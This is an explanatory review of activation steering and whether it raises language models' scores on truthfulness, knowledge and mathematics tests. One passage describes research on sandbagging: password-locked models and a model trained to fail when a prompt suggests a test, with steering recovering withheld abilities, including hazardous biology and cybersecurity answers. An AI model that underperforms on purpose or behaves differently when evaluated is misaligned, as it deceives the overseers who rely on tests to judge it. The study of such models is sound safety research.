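# Does Activation Steering Raise Benchmark Scores? The Record on Reasoning, Truthfulness and Knowledge

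## What is activation steering, and what counts as a gain?

Activation steering is a family of methods that change what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes while it runs. The weights, the billions of parameters that training adjusts, stay the same, so whoever runs the model can switch the edit off or vary its size. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) traces the technique to image generation, where Larsen and colleagues used it in 2016 to change attributes of generated pictures. Subramani and colleagues proposed it for language models in 2022 as an alternative to fine-tuning (further training of the weights) that takes less computation. From 2023, interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, used it to control tone, topic and safety-related behaviour. Other papers have since reported that the same kind of edit raises scores on tests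 of truthfulness, knowledge, mathematics and logic. Raising scores is harder than making a model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply, a well-known demonstration of steering, because the model has to get more answers right.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel to copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. The heads and the network add their results to the vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework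 for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total, which is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added, the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can add another vector to it, and later layers will process that vector like any other layer's output. Elhage and colleagues also point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so an edit at a middle layer can affect every layer after it. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that a vector's effect on the output depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows, so the same vector can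 have different effects in different places.

### The steering rule

The usual edit is an addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the steering vector, α the steering strength and h' the activation that the later layers receive. A 2025 survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, lists several alternatives to linear addition but ranks it as the most popular method.

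Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Over a set of good texts, say correct answers, the average activation is (2.0, 1.0), and over a set of bad texts it is (1.0, 1.5). Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (1.0, −0.5). Now the model reaches a new question with h = (0.5, 0.5), and a researcher steers at strength 2:

h' = (0.5 + 2 × 1.0, 0.5 + 2 × (−0.5)) = (2.5, −0.5)

The first number is now above the good average of 2.0, and the second is well below both averages. Strength 1 would have given (1.5, 0.0). Overshooting also harms real models' responses. Wu and colleagues found that raising the strength steadily lowered the score for staying on the user's request, whichever method produced the vector.

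The subtraction in the example is called difference in means. The early version in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. There are other ways to get v:

- A principal component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most. In the version Wu and colleagues tested, the set holds only positive examples, so nothing forces the direction to separate good from bad.
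- A linear probe is a simple classifier. Training finds weights w such that h·w is high for one class of text and low for the other, and w then serves as v.
- Gradient descent can optimise v directly, by adding it during training and adjusting it until the desired responses become more probable. Researchers can also reward correct answers instead of supplying responses to imitate.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as a few active items from a large dictionary. Each item, or SAE feature, has a direction, and that direction can be v.

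Wu and colleagues compared these methods on 500 concepts in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They measured how well each direction detects a concept using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also scored steering with each direction from 0 to 2, combining presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

| Source of v | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
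| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Trained vector, simplest form | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Trained vector, ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The probe detects concepts as well as difference in means but steers less than half as well, so a direction that predicts a property does not necessarily produce it. Training helps only when done carefully. The simplest trained vector came last, while ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues trained jointly for detection and steering, came first. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to the steering strength, which earlier work fixed at 1 during training. They train the strength together with the direction.

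To apply a steering vector, researchers must choose a layer, token positions and a strength. On Gemma-2-9B, difference in means scored 0.322 at layer 20 but 0.158 at layer 31. Some methods edit every layer, and inference-time intervention, an influential 2023 method, edits the outputs of selected attention heads. The 2023 activation-engineering method added its vector at the start of the prompt, while contrastive activation addition added one at every token after the prompt. Bao and colleagues edited only a few prompt tokens because, they argue, editing every generated token can degrade the text. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), citing several earlier papers, describes results as highly sensitive to strength. The best strength differs from vector to vector, and Bao and colleagues say that finding it takes hundreds of sampled responses for each one.

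### Adding a vector or setting a coordinate

Adding moves every activation by the same amount, wherever it started. A second operation looks up where the activation sits along the direction and moves it to a chosen place. Let u be v rescaled to length 1. The coordinate of h along u is h·u, and the edit is

h' = h − (h·u)u + tu

where t is the target value. In the two-number example u is about (0.894, −0.447). The coordinate of h = (0.5, 0.5) is 0.22 and that of the good average is 1.34. Setting t = 1.34 gives h' = (1.5, 0.0). Now take an activation that already equals the good average, (2.0, 1.0). Setting leaves it alone, while adding at strength 2 sends it to (4.0, 0.0). Setting a coordinate is thus the same as adding with a strength computed afresh for each activation. With t = 0 the edit deletes the direction altogether, which researchers call ablation or projection. Yet another variant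 multiplies the existing coordinate, and *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) notes its limit: scaling cannot bring in a feature that was absent to begin with.

The choice of intervention can decide whether an experiment succeeds. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, studied password-locked models, which researchers train to answer well only when the prompt contains a password. Hofstätter and colleagues had reported in 2025 that adding a vector failed to unlock such models. In the locked model Qwen2.5-1.5B, Le and colleagues found the locked state at −28 along their direction and the unlocked state at +68. As they gradually moved the coordinate from the first value to the second, accuracy stayed at the locked level, jumped about 61% of the way along (near +31) and then levelled off. Deleting the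 direction sets the coordinate to 0, which is short of the jump, and recovered only 26% of the lost score. Setting the coordinate to its unlocked value recovered 94% to 101% across eleven locked models.

Adding a vector could in principle clear the same threshold, since a shift of 96 moves −28 to +68. Setting the value instead uses data to determine the right distance. Setting doesn't always work better, though. When Wu and colleagues fixed SAE features at a chosen value instead of adding their directions, the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.088.

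### The tests

Six tests come up often in this literature. TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer falsely, such as those about popular misconceptions. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. For example, if someone saves $25 a month for two years and spends $400 on a car repair, the model must work out that $200 is left. MATH500 contains 500 problems from a larger collection of school competition mathematics. AMC problems come from the American Mathematics Competitions for secondary-school students, and AIME is the harder invitational exam for students who do well on the AMC.

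A test's format affects how steering can change its score. On a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can compare the probabilities the model gives to the answer options without the model writing anything. The mathematics tests need a written solution and a final answer that a program can find. A test's size also affects how much evidence a gain provides. AIME has thirty problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering raised one model's AIME 2024 score from 10.0 to 11.1 (±5.7), a gain of a third of one problem. The same model's MATH500 score rose from 52.5 to 57.6 (±1.9), which is much better evidence that steering helped.

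General steering benchmarks often use these tests instead to measure the damage steering does. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses MMLU, MATH and TruthfulQA to check for side effects when a model is steered to express an unrelated concept.

### What a gain has to beat

The obvious comparison for a steered model is the same model without steering, on the same questions with the same prompt. It is also the weakest, because it doesn't show whether a simpler method would have done as well.

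A good prompt is the easiest baseline to run, and a weak one can make steering look better by comparison. Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt on Gemma-2-2B. A fixed instruction naming the concept raised concept expression by 0.77 points on a scale of 0 to 2. Short steering contexts that a language model wrote for each concept raised it by 0.96, with less loss of relevance to the user's request. A few-shot prompt, which shows the model some solved examples, is the natural baseline when the steering vector was built from the same examples. Fine-tuning on the same data shows how much the data can improve the model when its weights may change. Many papers use LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices.

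The random-vector control tests whether any push of that size would have changed the score. Yang and colleagues shuffle the good and bad labels and then take the difference in means as usual. Le and colleagues use a random direction of equal length, which recovered almost none of the lost accuracy on the locked models. Yang and colleagues also reversed their vectors. Weak steering had sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target concept, but the improvement vanished or became a loss when they flipped the direction, so it came from the direction itself and not from small disturbances in general.

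All of these comparisons are invalid if the researcher uses the test questions to pick the layer and strength. *RealControlBench* (2026) avoided this by building vectors from 160 MATH500 problems, choosing the layer and strength on 60 others, and running the frozen configuration once on the remaining 280. It then applied that configuration to AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 without retuning.

### Three meanings of "gain"

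Even a well-controlled rise in score may reflect an ability the model already had. This is clearest in locked models, which are trained to withhold an ability they are known to have. Researchers often report the gap recovered, which is the steered score minus the weak score, divided by the strong score minus the weak score. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make a model fail whenever the prompt suggested a test. It answered 85% of questions correctly without that cue and 4% with it, and setting the coordinate recovered 99% of the gap. That is a gain of about 80 points over the failing state but no gain over the model's best score. The team also fitted a direction on grade-school science questions and used it to recover withheld answers about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The science questions contained none of those answers, so the answers must already have been in the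 model.

Scores may also rise because steering changes the style of the answers. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning and counted an answer as correct only if it appeared inside a box command from mathematical typesetting. The base model Llama-3.1-8B, trained only to continue text, scored 1.08% on GSM8K without the vectors and 70.36% with them. The instruction-tuned version scored 66.03% before steering, so some of the base model's deficit was probably a failure to present answers in the required form. Sinii and colleagues did not measure how much. Vectors built from another model's work may have a similar problem. The *RealControlBench* team contrasted correct solutions by GPT-5.1 with the steered model's own attempts, so the resulting vector may carry GPT-5.1's writing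 style as well as whatever made its solutions correct.

The remaining possibility is that a trained vector teaches the model something new. Sinii and colleagues found that their vectors came close to full fine-tuning in most settings and beat it in a few, and they conclude that the reasoning skills were in the base model from the start. The vectors' small size supports this view. One vector for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers comes to about 131,000 numbers, against eight billion weights, and the same vectors apply to every question. But the argument depends on what they call a working assumption, that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. The scores cannot test that assumption, because a vector that had learned a useful new habit from thousands of training problems would raise them too. Vectors trained on GSM8K took the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B from 1.51% to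 48.69% on MATH, nearly as far as vectors trained on MATH itself, which reached 51.39%. Memorised solutions could not explain that transfer, but a general habit of working step by step could, and so could a habit of putting the answer in a box.

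## How does inference-time intervention raise TruthfulQA scores?

The best-known claim that steering makes a language model more accurate comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They worked mainly with LLaMA-7B, a base model Meta released in 2023, and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B further trained to follow instructions. Shifting the activations of a small share of Alpaca's attention heads while it wrote raised its TruthfulQA score from 32.5% to 65.1%. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the shift raised its accuracy only from 27.8% to 31.9%. The difference between these gains has a lot to do with how the test awards points.

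### How TruthfulQA awards points

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions meant to draw out popular falsehoods. Models trained on human text learn its superstitions as well as its facts. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but useless remark about glass. Lin and colleagues tested their early questions on the largest version and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family, so a false answer on this test doesn't necessarily mean that the true one was missing from the training data.

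Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answered "No comment" to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful. They therefore also score whether an answer is informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raised. Their human baseline, a single person, gave true answers 94% of the time and answers that were both true and informative 87% of the time.

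Li and colleagues' main score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, which can differ from the percentage of answers that are both. In Lin and colleagues' results for GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, 58% of the answers were true and 63% were informative, which gives a product of about 37%. Only 21% were both, because many of the true answers were evasions. Steered Alpaca's score of 65.1% can overstate the percentage that were both only slightly. Two percentages with that product add up to at least 161, so at least 61% of its answers must have been both truthful and informative.

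Human marking is expensive, so Li and colleagues used GPT-judge, a GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues had fine-tuned to label answers to TruthfulQA questions as true or false. It matched human verdicts 90% to 96% of the time on models left out of its training. But those models were all unsteered, and GPT-judge may be less accurate on the kinds of answers that steering produces. One reader of the forum post announcing *Inference-Time Intervention* read the published sample answers and guessed that 10% to 20% of the verdicts were wrong.

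The multiple-choice format needs no judge. The options are the reference answers, on average about three true and four false per question.

### From probes to a shift

Inference-time intervention (ITI) starts from TruthfulQA's reference answers. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and each head outputs 128 numbers per token.

1. Run the model on a question followed by one of its reference answers, and record the output of every head at the last token. Repeat for the other answers and questions.
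2. For each head, train a linear probe to predict from the 128 numbers whether the answer was true. Rank the heads by accuracy on examples kept out of the probe's training. The best head reached 83.3%.
3. Keep the K best heads. In each, the difference in means between true and false answers, rescaled to length 1, is the head's truthful direction u. Measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along u.
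4. While the model writes its answer, add ασu to the output of each chosen head, at every token.

After trying a range of values on TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues settled on K = 48 and α = 15. The edit therefore consists of 48 × 128 = 6,144 numbers, which are the same for every question. Each layer multiplies its heads' outputs by a fixed matrix before adding them to the residual stream. So at any one layer, ITI amounts to adding a constant vector to the stream, as in the basic steering rule, except that the vector has to pass through a few selected heads.

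ITI shifts all the activations in 48 heads by 15 standard deviations, which takes them well outside the range that ordinary answers produce, whatever their starting point. Suppose a head's activations for true and false answers form two bell curves of equal width. If a probe tells them apart 83.3% of the time, the centres of the curves are at most about two standard deviations apart. A shift of 15 then moves an activation from the centre of the false curve to about 13 standard deviations past the centre of the true one, rather than to a typical "true" value.

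### The 40-point gap

Li and colleagues designed the method in response to a gap of about 40 percentage points on TruthfulQA between the accuracy of probes trained on LLaMA-7B's activations and the accuracy of the model's written answers. The post announcing *Inference-Time Intervention* reports a wider gap, with 83% for the best probe and 30% for zero-shot answers. It suggests that models learn a good deal about real-world truth from their training text and lack only a reason to act on it.

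The two accuracies measure different tasks. A probe receives a finished answer and classifies it as true or false. With about three true and four false answers per question, always choosing "false" would be right about 56% of the time. The model has to write its own answer, a task with no comparable guessing rate, and evasive answers also lower its 30% score. The 83% is the accuracy of the best of 1,024 heads, and a top score picked from so many tends to be slightly inflated because some heads do well on a given set of examples by luck.

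The probe has also had training that the model has not. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared a probe with the probabilities that two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, gave to the possible answers on three sets of factual questions. The probe did better every time, but its margin for GPT-J ranged from 0.7 points on one set to more than 20 on another. Liu and colleagues point out that the probe learns from many labelled examples while the model answers zero-shot. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true question-answer pairs, its own answers beat the probe on two of the three sets, by 6.9 and 4.0 points.

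They also checked how often the probe was confidently right while the model was confidently wrong, as one would expect if the model encoded the correct answer but gave a different one. This was rare on two of the question sets and common only on the third, where the probe also made many errors. Most disagreements arose when the probe or the model had low confidence. The probe's confidence matched its accuracy much better than the model's did, which accounted for much of the probe's lead.

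### What steering did to the scores

To compare ITI with other ways of using the same data, Li and colleagues gave each method 5% of the questions (about 40, or some 300 question-answer pairs). The scores below are for LLaMA-7B and are calculated as truthfulness multiplied by informativeness.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1% |
| ITI | 43.5% |
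| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% |
| Few-shot prompting with ITI | 51.4% |

The unsteered figure looks sound, since Meta's report, *LLaMA* (2023), gives 29% true and informative answers for the same model. ITI adds 13 points to that, and few-shot prompting adds 19. Combining them adds 1.9 points over prompting alone. *Inference-Time Intervention* reports a standard deviation of about five points for ITI's score, so the 1.9-point gain could easily be noise, and even ITI's six-point deficit against prompting is not much larger than one standard deviation.

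Few-shot prompting is also the fairer comparison, because ITI uses the same kind of material. ITI puts no examples in the prompt, but it derives its probes, directions and settings from TruthfulQA's own answers. Lin and colleagues meant TruthfulQA as a zero-shot test, with no tuning of prompts or settings on its questions, and they suspected that few-shot scores would overstate how truthful a model is in real use, a concern that also applies to ITI's scores.

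Fine-tuning scored low because it had little data. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the ITI experiment on Alpaca and also fine-tuned the model on 60% of the questions. They used preference training, which raises the probability of a true answer relative to a false one. The fine-tuned model achieved a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness, far ahead of ITI. Steering beat fine-tuning in the 2023 comparison, but that comparison used only about 300 pairs and trained the model to imitate good answers.

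Alpaca's jump to 65.1% is much larger than LLaMA's, but its multiple-choice score rose only 4.1 points. Generation and multiple-choice scores respond to different changes. Wang and Veitch observe that a model may assign a true reference answer more probability than a false one yet generate neither, because both are less likely than the answer it would produce on its own. Conversely, a shift that makes the model's own answers more guarded can turn many false answers into acceptable ones while leaving the ranking of the reference answers almost unchanged. If ITI mainly made Alpaca better at telling true answers from false ones, its multiple-choice score should have risen a good deal more.

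The size of the effect also depends on the model and the judge. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied ITI to LLaMA2-7B-Chat, with GPT-5.1 judging the answers, and found that truthfulness rose only from 56.4% to 57.6%.

### Strength and the pull towards "I have no comment"

Li and colleagues found that the product score rises and then falls as the steering strength α grows. Stronger steering makes answers more truthful but less informative, and past a certain point the loss outweighs the gain. For example, a model whose answers are 60% true and 95% informative scores 57%. If more steering makes them 90% true but only 50% informative, the score drops to 45%.

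The steered model raises its score partly by declining to answer. The prompt before each question invites the reply "I have no comment", which counts as true. This reply is the reference answer in one of the forum post's two examples. Refusals cannot account for the whole gain at moderate steering strength, because 93.3% of the steered answers sampled in an appendix to *Inference-Time Intervention* were informative, while 54.5% were true.

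The steered answers may still succeed because of a change in manner. The reader who doubted GPT-judge found them more humble, more focused on facts and better at avoiding the traps in the questions. On this view, the vector makes the model write like a careful person, as a prompt asking for care would. Many TruthfulQA questions reward that care. Someone with little medical knowledge can deny that coughing stops a heart attack, or that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, just by doubting claims that sound like folklore.

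### Does the direction matter, and do the heads?

In one comparison, shifting the activations of 48 heads in a random direction raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to only 31.2%, while shifting them along the difference in means raised it to 42.3%. So the gain depends on the direction of the shift.

Li and colleagues also tried the probe's own weights as the direction, but the difference in means worked clearly better. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) offers an explanation. Suppose that truth lies along one direction of the activation space and an unrelated feature, such as the topic, lies along another that is not at right angles to it. Training the probe to classify well then tilts its direction away from the truth direction until the unrelated feature no longer affects its output.

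The probe's tilt away from the other feature helps it detect truth but makes it a worse steering direction. Say truth is the direction (1, 0) and the other feature is (0.6, 0.8). The probe that ignores the other feature is (0.8, −0.6), since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. This probe equals 1.25 times the truth direction minus 0.75 times the other one, so adding it to an activation increases truth but also removes some of the unrelated feature. In a difference in means, the unrelated feature cancels out if it is equally common among true and false answers, leaving (1, 0). When Marks and Tegmark edited the activations of LLaMA-2 models to make them treat false statements as true and true statements as false, difference-in-means directions had the most influence on the output.

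*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested several kinds of direction across 48 combinations of model and dataset, and the difference in means had the lowest success rate. The best probe changed the models' outputs in 41 of the 48 combinations. The advantage that Li and colleagues measured for the difference in means may therefore be specific to their heads and dataset.

ITI assumes that a head from which a probe can read truth is a good place to change it. In their replication, Wang and Veitch compared shifting the 16 best-ranked heads with shifting 16 random sets of 16 heads. The best-ranked heads did much better, and the random sets often had no noticeable effect. This looks like strong evidence that Alpaca handles truth in particular heads.

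Wang and Veitch then replaced ITI's simple shift with the best edit they could find for a given set of heads. They trained the edit with the same preference objective as before, but let it act only through those heads and let its strength vary with the activation. The random heads were often as good as the ranked ones, which kept a slight lead only on multiple choice, and both came close to full fine-tuning. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited alone, five matched the fully tuned model, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy. ITI's success is therefore weak evidence about where a model represents truth. Probe accuracy mostly helps to find heads where the difference-in-means shift works, and it can fail even at that. On one instruction-following task in *RealControlBench*, 650 heads gave perfect probes and ITI succeeded 0% of the time.

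### The transfer tests

If the vectors capture truth in general, they should also help on questions unrelated to popular misconceptions. Li and colleagues applied the vectors and settings from TruthfulQA, unchanged, to LLaMA-7B on three tests of knowledge, including Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) and TriviaQA (quiz questions).

| Test | Unsteered | With ITI |
|---|---|---|
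| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% |

All three scores rose, which counts in the method's favour. These formats give no credit for refusing, so a vector that only made the model evasive should not have raised the scores.

The first two tests, though, are much easier than the standard versions, in which the model writes its own answer. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write one false answer per question and checked whether LLaMA gave the true one a higher probability. On TriviaQA, the unsteered model was right 89.6% of the time in this format, against 50.0% in Meta's *LLaMA* report, where it had to write the answer. The written version of Natural Questions is harder still, and the same model scores 16.8% on it in *Llama 2* (2023). In the two-way format it scores 46.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, presumably because GPT-4's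 false answers sounded plausible. ITI raises that score to just above 50%.

The MMLU result is the most interesting of the three. Guessing among four options would score 25% on average, so the unsteered model was 10.7 points above chance, and ITI added another 4.5. That is a respectable gain for a vector built on questions about superstitions. The model may be using its knowledge better, or the shift may be cancelling a fixed bias in how it scores the options. The average score alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

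### Knowing and telling

The small size of the edit suggests that ITI brings out knowledge the model already has. The same argument applies to the vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained, but it is stronger here, because ITI's edit uses only 6,144 numbers, compared with their 131,000, and Li and colleagues scored it on questions that had not supplied the directions. When the steered model correctly names a person or a date, that fact must come from its weights.

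It is unclear how many of the new true answers reveal hidden knowledge, because GPT-judge marks a correct name, a cautious denial and "I have no comment" all as true. Caution gets no credit on multiple-choice TruthfulQA or the transfer tests, where the gains are between 1.5 and 4.7 points. Those gains are a better guide to how much hidden knowledge ITI brings out than the doubling on Alpaca.

The probes also may not have found truth. Marks and Tegmark warn that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with truth in its training data, and in their experiments this depended on the size of the model. For statements comparing two numbers, LLaMA-2-7B's activations grouped by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. Both kinds separated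 in the same direction only in LLaMA-2-70B. LLaMA-7B is about the size of the smallest of these models.

Even when a model's activations contain the right verdict, a simple fault can keep it out of the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered yes every time and scored 50%, since half of them did, while a probe on its activations was right 89.8% of the time. Judged by these two numbers, the model has a hidden ability of the kind Li and colleagues describe.

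Villuri and colleagues then looked at the margin, the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and for "no". Valid conclusions mostly had higher margins than invalid ones, but all the margins were above zero, so the model always answered "yes". Replacing the zero cut-off with a single value fitted on other problems raised accuracy to 81.0%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%, mainly by lowering the margins until they fell on both sides of zero.

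A constant steering vector added at the last layer also moves the cut-off, because it changes every question's margin by the same amount. Whether ITI works this way is untested. It acts earlier in the network, where the effect on the output can differ from question to question, and Villuri and colleagues did no steering. If ITI does move the cut-off, that would explain why adding it to few-shot prompting hardly raised LLaMA-7B's score, since prompting would already have moved the cut-off.

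If this account is right, an evaluator who can see a model's output probabilities can recover most of the missing accuracy without access to its activations. There was also less to recover in a larger model, Qwen3-4B, which answered 93.2% of the same problems correctly by itself, compared with 95.0% for the probe.

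## Do truthfulness gains carry over to knowledge tests?

Methods published since ITI have raised TruthfulQA scores much further, in one case by 29 points on a model with 32 billion parameters. The same steering lowered that model's MMLU score by seven points, so the TruthfulQA gain alone does not show that the model gets more facts right. Whether the two scores should rise together depends on what TruthfulQA rewards and on whether the model already contained the missing answers.

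### What a higher TruthfulQA score means

TruthfulQA's written format gives a model credit for avoiding popular falsehoods, even if it does so by declining to answer. Declining earns no credit in the multiple-choice formats. MC1 has one true answer and several false ones. MC2 includes several true answers and measures how much of the model's probability goes to them.

TruthfulQA's multiple-choice options can give away the answer. The researcher Alex Turner calculated in a forum post, *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), that simple tricks could answer 79.6% of the multiple-choice items with the question hidden. One trick is to eliminate options that imply each other. If one option is that "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about smoking weed and another is that it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only correct answer. The other trick is to pick the odd one out. When Turner had a Gemini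 model apply both, it got about two thirds of the items right.

*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) responded with a revised format that pairs one true answer with one false answer, which states the misconception and, where possible, matches the true answer in form and length. Evans and colleagues also argue that older scores are probably valid, because nearly all models did better with two options than with many, so the extra options can't have helped much. That is weak evidence, since guessing is also more likely to succeed with two options. It is more reassuring that, by their account, the original method scores each answer's probability separately, so the model never sees the other options and cannot look for the odd one out.

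The wording of the answers is a bigger problem for steering, because researchers often build vectors from those answers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features, such as word count and the number of negations. It identified true answers in the revised test with 68.9% accuracy without access to the questions. Most of its predictive power came from negation. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false ones. Some of this gap is legitimate, since "no" is often the right reply to a question about a myth.

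In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on the answer options alone and reached 83% on the revised test. Unlike the six-feature classifier, their model has general knowledge and may have used it to recognise some true statements, so style may not explain all of the 83%.

Namjoo and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on nine models' activations for TruthfulQA answers, much as ITI trains its probes. They tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and length typical of true answers. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer only 26.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On 131 pairs about ordinary facts, written without regard to style, it scored 63.4%, while the six-feature classifier scored 59.5%.

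The team also removed the 314 pairs whose wording most gave away the answer and retrained the classifiers on the other 476. The Llama classifier's accuracy on the reversed pairs rose to 45.0%, and five of the nine classifiers improved significantly. A steering direction taken from the full TruthfulQA may therefore point partly towards careful phrasing and sentences that begin with "No". The cleaned set dates from September 2026, after all the steering results below.

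### Truthfulness steering after 2023

*Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) avoids this worry by deriving its direction from general instructions. Zou and colleagues ran models on each instruction twice, asking once for a truthful answer and once for an untruthful one, and derived the direction from the difference in activations. Adding it as a fixed vector raised the MC1 score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 31.0% to 34.1% and that of the 13B version from 35.9% to 42.4%. A stronger variant runs each test question under both requests and uses the difference for that question as the vector. It reached 47.9% and 54.0%, respectively, but needed more than three times the computation.

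Zou and colleagues found that telling the model to be truthful didn't help, but asking it to rate the truth of each option on a seven-step scale did. With this prompt and no change to the activations, the 13B model scored 50.3% and the 70B model rose from 29.9% to 59.2%, though the 7B model barely improved. For the 13B model, at least, the prompt beat the fixed vector and came close to the more compute-intensive method.

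Wang, Yang and Peng (2024), in *Semantics-Adaptive Activation Intervention for LLMs via Dynamic Steering Vectors*, also made the edit depend on the input. Their method, SADI, finds the parts of the network whose activations differ most between right and wrong answers. It then multiplies the current input's activations in those places, so the edit differs for each question. Applied to attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat, SADI raised the product of truthfulness and informativeness from 66.5% to 76.6%, but MC1 only from 33.4% to 35.9%.

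SADI also produced the clearest example of the two formats giving opposite results. When Wang and colleagues edited the model's hidden states instead of its heads, MC2 rose from 51.1% to 92.9%, but the share of truthful written answers fell from 66.8% to 35.1%, and the product score fell to 25.4%. They suggest that hidden states are especially sensitive to the multiple-choice format. The edit may have captured how true options look, though they did not test this.

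*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to decide when to steer. After each token, the probes estimate how likely the answer is to be going wrong. If the estimate passes a threshold, the method deletes the last ten tokens and rewrites them, steering in proportion to the estimate. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the product score rose from 66.5% to 80.6% and MC1 from 33.4% to 48.7%. Truthfulness rose to 93.9% but informativeness fell from 99.5% to 85.8%, so some of the old trade-off remained. Without the deletion and rewriting, the product score was 62.1%, lower than with no steering.

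ITI itself has not always worked on newer models. In *REAL* (2025), it lowered MC1 from 40.2% to 24.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 38.6% to 36.7% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. REAL's own method instead chooses heads using a small network trained to separate the activations of true and false answers, and it raised MC1 from the same baselines to 44.4% and 42.1%.

REAL also shows how much scores on written answers depend on the judge. With OpenAI's gpt-5-mini as judge, only 5.3% of unsteered Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers counted as informative, and the product score was 1.75%. Wang and colleagues used judges fine-tuned for TruthfulQA and got 99.5% and 66.5% for the same model. The prompts may also have differed. Either way, a ten-point gain means little unless both scores come from the same judge and prompt.

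The largest gains on written answers come from Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. Their method, A-LQR, sets a target coordinate along a difference-in-means direction at every layer, measures how far the current activation is from it, and calculates the correction using an approximation of the later layers. Product scores rose by 17 to 29 points on the four models in their main results. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports gains on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B from a much smaller test. It used 81 TruthfulQA questions, split between building the vector and evaluating it, so one answer moves the score by more than a point.

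*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, tested five steering methods on three models to reduce invented facts and answers that contradict a supplied text. The effects were modest and inconsistent, while the same methods worked much better at suppressing refusals. One of the tests uses questions drawn from Wikipedia and is closer to a knowledge test than TruthfulQA is.

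### Can a fixed vector release a fact?

A fixed vector cannot supply a different answer to each question. If a model never learned who wrote a certain novel, a vector could push it towards "Jane Austen", but it would also push the model towards that answer on the next question.

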